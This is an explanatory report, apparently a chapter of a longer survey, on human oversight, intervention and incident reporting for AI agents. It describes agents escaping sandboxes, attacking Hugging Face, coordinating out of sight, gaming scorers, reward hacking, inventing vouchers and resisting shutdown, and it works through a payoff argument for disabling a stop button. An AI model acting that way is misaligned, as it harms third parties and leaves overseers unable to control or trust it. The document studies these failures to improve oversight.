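Claude can also help by stopping to ask a question, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question such as "Which Dana?" shows the reviewer exactly where to look, but an agent that has mistaken the wrong Dana for the right one will not ask it.

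### Reviewing an agent's code for months

Reviewers can also develop a fixed habit when they have plenty of time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who submitted 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth.

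Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code per review, and the decline was concentrated among those whose approval rates had risen. The median wait for a review increased from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this is because queues were longer, not because reviewers were reading more closely.

Better agents could explain the rise in approval of their code. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of their code. But approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the main cause. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

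In signal detection terms, a rising approval rate could mean that reviewers had become more reluctant to object, noticed fewer problems, or had fewer problems to find. Telling these apart requires knowing which of the approved changes were bad. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of the same problem, again found a steady rise in approvals, but no decline in the language of the reviews. This makes it less likely that reviewers had become careless in general, though a well-worded review can still miss a bug.

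### When explanations help

The evidence suggests that explaining a system's output does not reliably help reviewers. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, people were worse at correcting a model's errors when they could see how it worked. More recent research has not overturned these findings. Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations and transparency do not guarantee that people will understand a system or intervene reliably.

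An explanation that sounds equally convincing for right and wrong answers makes a reviewer more willing to accept both. This lowers both the false-alarm rate and recall (the share of wrong answers caught), but doesn't change d′, which measures how well the reviewer tells right answers from wrong ones. Extra information improves d′ only if it looks different when something is wrong. For example, "This command will delete 48,000 files" helps a reviewer notice an unwanted deletion, while "This command tidies the folder" could just as easily describe a harmless command.

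Several other measures have had some success. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met system errors during training became better at recognising them later. Reviewers can also form their own opinion before they see the system's answer, so that the answer does not influence it. In one design for classification tasks, the system gives the person a short list of possible answers to choose from when its confidence is low. On certain tasks, this produced more accurate results than letting the person choose freely.

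People have also corrected a deployed system's mistakes. An evaluation cited by Green and by Sterz and colleagues found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the erroneous scores an algorithm gave to reports of neglect and abuse.

Reducing the number of requests may help most. If a classifier cleared 196 of the 200 requests in the earlier example, the user could review the remaining four in eight minutes, at two minutes each. Those four would also be more likely to matter. Auto mode works somewhat like this, since it returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. With this approach, however, the user depends on the classifier for everything it clears, including any dangerous actions it misses.

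### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

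- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Sterz and colleagues find that the list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but barely addresses the reviewer's intentions. It also doesn't require reviewers to understand the system's inputs. A loan officer who knows exactly what a credit score means could still miss that the system had the applicant's income wrong. Article 26 separately requires deployers to give reviewers the competence, training, authority and support they need.

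The Act's duty concerning automation bias is weaker than it may seem, because it only requires providers to enable awareness of the bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness does not remove the bias, which persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system, according to research that Green cites. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the Act names this bias but omits others, along with exhaustion and lack of motivation.

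Article 14 sets no minimum recall and no method for measuring whether oversight is effective. Technical standards may supply some of this, but courts will have the final say. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so these rules would not apply to the approval prompts in Claude Code.

The Article is stricter about remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with paired monitors, this helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes, and a second person who defers to the first adds nothing. Gaube and colleagues found a similar danger when they applied their framework to hiring, where two official overseers could each leave the problem to the other. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false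 match can deprive someone of their liberty.

### A safeguard or a scapegoat?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Many of the 41 policies Green surveyed allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions as long as a person has some say in the outcome. Green objects that most research finds that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

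If human oversight does not work, Green continues, requiring it gives false reassurance about systems that governments should not be using. It also shifts blame onto the people who operate those systems. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

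Sterz and colleagues reply that poor results under bad conditions are no reason to give up on human oversight. A reviewer's effectiveness depends on the system's design, the workload and the reviewer's authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops in which participants helped design oversight work, recommends giving reviewers stimulating tasks, autonomy and a chance to master the job. These could help reviewers stay attentive and want to do the work well.

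This reply also limits who can fairly be blamed, because Sterz and colleagues hold that someone without causal power, epistemic access or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome. People seem to sense this. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. An employer who gives a reviewer only a nominal role should not expect that person to feel responsible, though the experiment does not show that a real choice prevents more crashes.

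The two sides partly agree. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but says it is an open question by how much. Green mainly wants government agencies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The EU's data protection supervisor also warns, in EDPS (2025), that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability.

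Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A person reviewing a computer command is in a better position because they can work out what the command would do. Most of Anthropic's testers still missed the danger, which supports Green's view that organisations should not assume oversight works.

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some, a test that also works for the people who read a monitor's flags. If reviewers caught 80% of 50 planted errors, the estimate would be accurate to within about 11 percentage points. The organisation also needs to count false alarms on harmless cases, or it cannot tell better judgement from greater caution. If the reviewers catch only one error in seven, as the testers did, managers who know this and keep the arrangement are responsible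 for the errors that get through.

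## Stopping, limiting and reversing an AI system

Once a monitor or reviewer has found a real problem, somebody has to act on it. They may only need to block one email, or they may have to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use. Narrow interventions are quick and easy but leave the rest of the system running. Wider ones stop more of it, but they take more effort and affect people who had nothing to do with the problem.

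### From one permission to the power supply

The times in this table are rough and assume that someone has already decided to act.

| Intervention | Who can do it | How fast | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a permission | The owner or deployer | Before the run starts | Anything the agent did while it had the permission |
| Block one action | A real-time monitor or the user | Seconds | Earlier steps, such as reading a private file |
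| End a session | The user, deployer or model provider | Seconds | Messages already sent, and programs the agent started elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials | The service that issued them, or the account's administrator | Seconds to hours | Copies of data, and access through other credentials |
| Roll back a version | The developer, if it kept the old version | Minutes to days | Actions the faulty version took |
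| Withdraw a model | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Hours to days | Copies of the weights that other people hold |
| Pause training | The developer | Minutes, if staff are ready | What saved versions have already learned |
| Cut power to the hardware | The data centre's operator | Seconds to minutes | Copies running elsewhere |

An agent can respond to a blocked action by looking for another way to get the same result. OpenAI argues that checking single actions is not enough to track the intent of models that run for hours or days. Blocking therefore works better with a second rule, such as ending a session after several blocks. Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI halted all internal access to one long-running model after it tried to get around security restrictions, and later restored limited access with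 new safeguards.

Ending a session stops the agent but not the sub-agents or scheduled jobs it has created. The person ending the session needs a list of these. Identifiers that link an agent to everything it creates can be used to produce that list.

Cutting the power stops everything running on the machines, including the work of customers who have done nothing wrong. The weights remain on disk, so anyone with access can restart the model when the power returns.

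### The timing condition

An intervention prevents harm only if it takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible. Counting from the moment the agent acts, the condition is:

T(detection) + T(triage) + T(decision) + T(execution) < T(irreversible)

Triage means working out whether an alarm is real and how serious it is.

In this invented example, a company's agent mistakenly schedules 40 payments to the wrong bank accounts at 14:00. The bank sends scheduled payments at 17:00, so the company has three hours to cancel them.

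| Stage | What takes the time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor runs once an hour and needs 5 minutes | 5 to 65 |
| Triage | A reviewer works through earlier flags first | 45 |
| Decision | The finance manager is in a meeting | 60 |
| Execution | Staff cancel the payments one by one | 20 |
| Total | | 130 to 190 |

About one time in six, the transcript would wait more than 50 minutes for the monitor's next run, and the money would leave before anyone could stop it. This would happen even though the average total, 160 minutes, looks fast enough.

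Running the existing monitor every half hour would cut the longest total time to 160 minutes, while a more accurate monitor would not help here. The company could also save an hour by letting the reviewer freeze payments without asking the manager. Or it could ask the bank to hold new payments until the next morning. Like a backup or a recycle bin, this delay gives people more time without making anyone work faster.

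If the bank sent payments instantly, the company could stop a payment only by withholding permission or blocking it in real time. The company could still limit its losses by capping how fast the agent can spend. With a cap of €500 an hour and a response time of 190 minutes, the agent could lose at most about €1,600.

OpenAI's monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For the most severe alerts, the responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the default is to stop when nobody is sure. This would still be far too slow for an agent like the one that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

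Automatic shutdown removes the time for triage and decision, but it also stops harmless runs. If p is the chance that an alert is correct, H the harm that a stop would prevent and C the cost of a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when:

p > C / (C + H)

If a needless stop costs €1,000 and the harm would cost €99,000, the threshold is 1%. The company should then stop the run even if 99 alerts in 100 are false. But staff who keep losing work to false alarms may find ways to switch off the shutdown system.

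OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It makes sense to give these powers to different people, because the team that lost work has the strongest reason to restart early.

### Least permission

Withholding a permission means nobody has to stop the agent in time, because it cannot take the action. Security engineers follow the principle of "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as it needs it. The shop's agent needed to edit one price list, so it did not need access to the whole shop folder.

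*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent has more access than its task requires. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The sandbox allowed more than the testers wanted, so the agents did not have to break out of it. At that rate, a trial of ten runs would have had a more than 40% chance of showing no such actions.

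Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes matching an AI system's limits to its setting. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, considers the methods for judging a model's capabilities and tendencies too immature to build rules on. Its framework instead covers three things outside the model:

- **Deployment context** is where people use the system and for what. Apollo counts military use, critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes, and asks whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
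- **Affordances** are what the system's tools and surroundings make possible. For each one, the deployer asks whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it.
- **Permissions** are what the system may do with its tools. The deployer grants the minimum and weighs the benefit of each extra permission against the oversight it would lose.

Under this approach, the same model might be allowed to edit a recipe website freely but only to read sensor data and draft advice at a power station. Apollo also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. This is a reason to require another person's approval before a user widens an agent's permissions in a high-stakes setting.

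The framework is hardest to apply to general tools. A deployer can list what an agent could do with a calendar, but not what it could do with a terminal, which can run almost any program. Narrow permissions also lead to more approval requests, and Claude Code's users approve the vast majority of those. A fixed set of permissions for each type of task would avoid many of these requests.

Apollo Research expects commercial and strategic pressure to widen AI systems' permissions over time. It thinks society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could set off a disaster that is very hard to contain. It recommends delaying that state, giving up some deployments altogether, and preparing emergency plans that people can carry out quickly.

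### Why containment needs detection

After agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, AI companies quickly tightened their containment. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology (Verma, 2026), argues that containment and control both depend on seeing what AI is doing, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

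Even a very good sandbox will fail if agents try to escape it often enough. If it holds in 99.9% of runs, the chance of at least one escape in 5,000 runs is over 99%. If nobody notices the first escape, the flaw that allowed it remains unfixed in every later run.

On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding a service that its agents had misused and revoked their credentials, but the agents regained unauthorised internet access the same day. The leaders of the response had not known how much the agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen signs of it in late May.

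Verma's claim is slightly too strong, because a sandbox can contain a model even when nobody is watching. But the sandbox's owner won't know whether it has worked, and so won't know when to use a wider intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and to end the exercise if the model goes beyond its instructions.

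### Would a system resist being switched off?

All these interventions are less reliable if the system works against them. In theory, almost any goal could give it a reason to do so, even without a fear of death or a wish to survive, because it cannot finish its task after someone switches it off.

Suppose an agent gets a payoff of V for finishing its task, there is a probability q that someone will stop it first, and disabling the stop button reduces its payoff by c. Its expected payoff is (1 − q)·V if it leaves the button alone and V − c if it disables it. The agent does better by disabling the button whenever c < q·V. With V = 100, q = 5% and c = 1, its expected payoff is 95 if it leaves the button alone and 99 if it disables it.

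A developer could try to stop an agent from resisting shutdown by rewarding it with an amount K whenever someone stops it. If K is less than V, the value the agent expects from continuing to run, the agent still has a reason to resist. If K is greater than V, it gains by getting itself switched off. If K equals V, it has no reason to interfere either way, but nobody knows how to measure V for a real agent.

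In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to keep a system from learning to avoid interruptions when people interrupt it repeatedly. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. Whenever it rains while the robot is outside, a person stops it and carries it in. The robot may learn from this that outdoor work earns little reward, and stay indoors.

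They call an agent safely interruptible if the interruptions do not prevent it from learning what would be best without them. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

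- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. An interruption replaces the robot's next action with one that a person has chosen. Sarsa uses the value of that action in its target, so the estimate for going outside falls. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whatever the person made the robot do, so the interruption does not lower the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

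The proof treats an interruption as a change in the agent's own actions. If the agent experienced it as part of the world, like a broken wheel, Q-learning would learn to avoid it. The proof also covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions. A system that can reason about a shutdown it has never experienced could still conclude that it would lose by being shut down. Nor does the proof cover how developers train today's language models.

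Palisade Research found in experiments that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models often interfered with their own shutdown, even when clearly instructed to allow it.

Developers can respond by keeping the means of stopping an agent out of its reach, as they do with logs. They can also train models to treat stopping as an acceptable result. OpenAI is expanding its use of training rewards for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. These rewards reduce a model's incentive to continue regardless of the consequences, but they do not establish that it would let someone stop it halfway through a task it could finish.

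### What companies and governments stopped in 2026

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a version saved before this behavior began, changed the training tasks and resumed training. The rollback undid nearly everything because the company had not yet released the model. Rolling back a released agent would not undo actions it had already taken, such as sending emails.

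Anthropic's later stops concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the results. Each task, with its tools and scoring, is called an environment. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month, because staff were creating them faster than anyone could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. In the summer, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review.

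After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that 95% of the agents involved ran on the quarantined model. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, so isolating one model did not remove every source of the behaviour.

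A second pause followed within weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to a separate escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, when a kill switch also failed. Companies can find such faults earlier by holding unannounced drills in which staff time how long it takes to stop a harmless run.

Governments can also force a developer to withdraw a model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days in which even customers with harmless uses had no access. The order could work because Anthropic ran the models itself and had not published their weights.

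### Should developers agree on a limit?

A company that pauses alone loses time to its competitors, so it has a reason to keep the pause short. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

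OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested a way to measure this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss and the perplexity are:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better. OpenAI measures perplexity on code from its private collection after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

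The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) for OpenAI's models when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

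They may not have long to agree on one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees several problems with using it as a limit.

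Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have almost the same loss (about 0.904) but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer might, for instance, leave code out of pretraining to get a worse score on a coding text and teach the model to program later.

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has some evidence of that danger. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model would take a long series of harmful actions to get a high score, and none of the released models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Because the environments had known faults, the experiment shows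 that badly designed reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour, but not that more reinforcement learning always will.

Companies would also need to measure loss on a common scale. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, so only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but the companies would still have to use the same text. That text would have to stay secret from all of them, since a model trained on it would have a misleadingly low loss.

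Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough to go further. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair for limits that each company can lift when it considers its own safeguards adequate. It would be less fair if the companies fixed the milestones in advance, for example by requiring a monitor to catch a set share of planted attacks with few enough false alarms for people to review every flag.

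## Reporting and investigating incidents

Pausing a system limits the damage, but somebody still has to find out what went wrong and warn others who run similar systems. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier, but the company worked out what its agents had done only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

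### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it never meant to release. For these tests, it switched off the usual cyber safeguards and gave the agents no direct internet access. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had improvised on an internal server, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

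The dates in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
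| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the internal server | Responders find that agents have taken control of the server, and rebuild it. Tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flags unusual requests, and responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |

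The team that saw the message board in May had spotted a warning sign, but in early July the leaders of incident response still did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may be why nobody passed the warning on. The company is now writing rules on what staff must escalate. Its examples include unauthorised coordination between agents, so such a rule would have applied 46 days before the attack.

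On 27 June the responders found the test and the message board, yet the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice. One likely explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about scanning can look like a sign that the test is working. It was odd, though, that agents that should have been isolated were cooperating. A pause would have lost some computing time and delayed a benchmark result, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified one.

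The strongest signal came on 5 July, and OpenAI treated it as a security fault. Responders closed the agents' route into the server and told the software's maker about the flaw. But OpenAI then gave the same models the same kind of test, including some tasks that were impossible as set. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet.

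OpenAI was not monitoring these agents' reasoning during the attack. Its monitoring had focused on staff's use of coding agents, so the 99.9% coverage it reported in March did not include research tests like this one.

At that point, each company had part of the explanation. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, while OpenAI was asking whether it was one of the victims. The two companies compared credentials on 20 July, and the link was clear within a day. Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reported that all work on that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but then found another version still running on 29 July.

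These signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled in the same weeks, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule strict enough to stop the June run would also have stopped dozens of harmless ones. The possibility of many false alarms is a weaker excuse for 5 July, because discovering that agents had taken control of a company server cannot have been routine.

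### Three investigators and six days

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

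On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that believed OpenAI's account might concentrate on hiding the solutions, which would do little about agents trying to pass impossible tasks. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

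The investigation had several limits:

- **Period.** OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- **Questions.** The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes.
- **Data.** For the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Only on the third did it receive nearly 1,200 transcripts covering most of the agents that had used the message board.
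- **The main model.** The investigators could not run it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. Greenblatt, quoted by Jackson and Ford, wrote that the team's understanding of events and of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit. Had the work ended on schedule, the limit on data would have made the report less accurate, and the public would have had no way of knowing.

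The records were not entirely secure. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to machines running the server. METR saw no sign that an agent had deleted messages, but could not rule it out. The team also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, although AI auditors still make many mistakes.

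The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigator needs: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. In this case the team got most of the transcripts and the interviews, but it could not run every model or have the training data searched, which would help explain how the models came to behave this way. OpenAI had a good safety reason to lock the main model away, but a supervised copy on an isolated machine could have let investigators rerun the key decisions.

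OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outside investigators before its own investigation had finished. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. Jackson and Ford also give OpenAI credit, but object that a company with a great deal at stake chose the investigators and decided what they saw. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some choices in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

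The report is therefore fairly strong evidence about what the agents did, since the team read raw reasoning and checked sources against each other. It provides no evidence about whether OpenAI's staff responded properly, and the explanations for each missed signal depend on the company's own account.

### Other agent incidents of 2026

Several other cases became public during the year:

- In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape an isolated system, and it went further than asked by reaching the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.
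- Three Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests, and two of the organisations had not noticed, as reported by Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.
- OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.
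- On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.
- In late July, the agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project during the UK AI Security Institute's tests also invented people to vouch for it, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes.
- Meta disclosed that its agents had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Mission Local.

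In at least three of these cases, nobody was using a dedicated monitor to watch the agents. Outside researchers found the wiki. AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed until OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts. *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* (McCann, 2026) reports that the intrusions happened in April and that Anthropic confirmed them by 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure.

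### Incidents and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have done so but did not (a near miss). Under that definition, OpenAI had an incident by 26 May, when agents reached the internet without permission. A definition that requires harm to somebody outside the company would not have applied until July.

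Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. But it is hard to decide which ones to report. AI models try to cheat on tasks very often, and a regulator that received a report on every attempt would have too many to review, the same problem a company's own reviewers have with alerts.

A workable reporting rule could depend on which boundary the agent crossed. A developer might promptly report any agent that reached a system outside its test or evaded a security control, even if it did no harm. A quarterly count would be enough for attempts that the sandbox stopped. Under this rule, the internet access on 26 May and the server takeover that responders discovered on 5 July would both have required a prompt report.

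### What a report should contain

AISI's account of its own incident is a useful example to follow. It explains how the institute discovered the problem, which safeguards it had turned off, what contributed to the behaviour and what it still does not know. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agent had been acting since 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI also admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

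The report gives totals as well as examples, so readers can work out rates. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Without the totals, readers would know only that one model took 17 of the 19 actions, and could not tell whether that was because AISI had tested it more.

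A good report should include at least the following:

1. A timeline that starts with the first signal, and records who saw it and what they decided.
2. The models, their instructions and permissions, and any safeguards that staff had switched off.
3. The number of runs examined and the number with problems.
4. The harm, the harm that nearly happened, and when the developer told the people affected.
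5. The causes, including mistakes by staff and faults in the test.
6. The changes, with a date for each, and the questions that remain open.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions in detail but covers staff decisions only briefly. It records the advice not to stop the June run but does not explain it, and OpenAI says it is reviewing its processes separately. Other organisations can copy a technical fix from such a report but learn little about how a competent team came to dismiss a correct alarm.

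### What public databases miss

Two public projects try to collect such cases. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project in which people submit published reports and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage and uses AI to summarise and classify it. The monitor labels an event an "incident" if harm occurred and a "hazard" if harm was only plausible.

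Both are useful for finding examples, but they depend on published accounts, and accounts of the same incident can conflict. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the intrusions to between April and July, while McCann places them in April and their discovery in July. A researcher studying how long such events go unnoticed could draw quite different conclusions from the two versions.

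The databases are even less reliable as a measure of how often incidents happen. For an event to appear, somebody must notice it, disclose it and get it into the news. If the chances of these steps were 40%, 25% and 80% (invented figures), only 8% of incidents would reach a database. If companies became twice as likely to disclose incidents, the count would double without any change in safety. A company that hides its incidents would also look safer than one that reports them.

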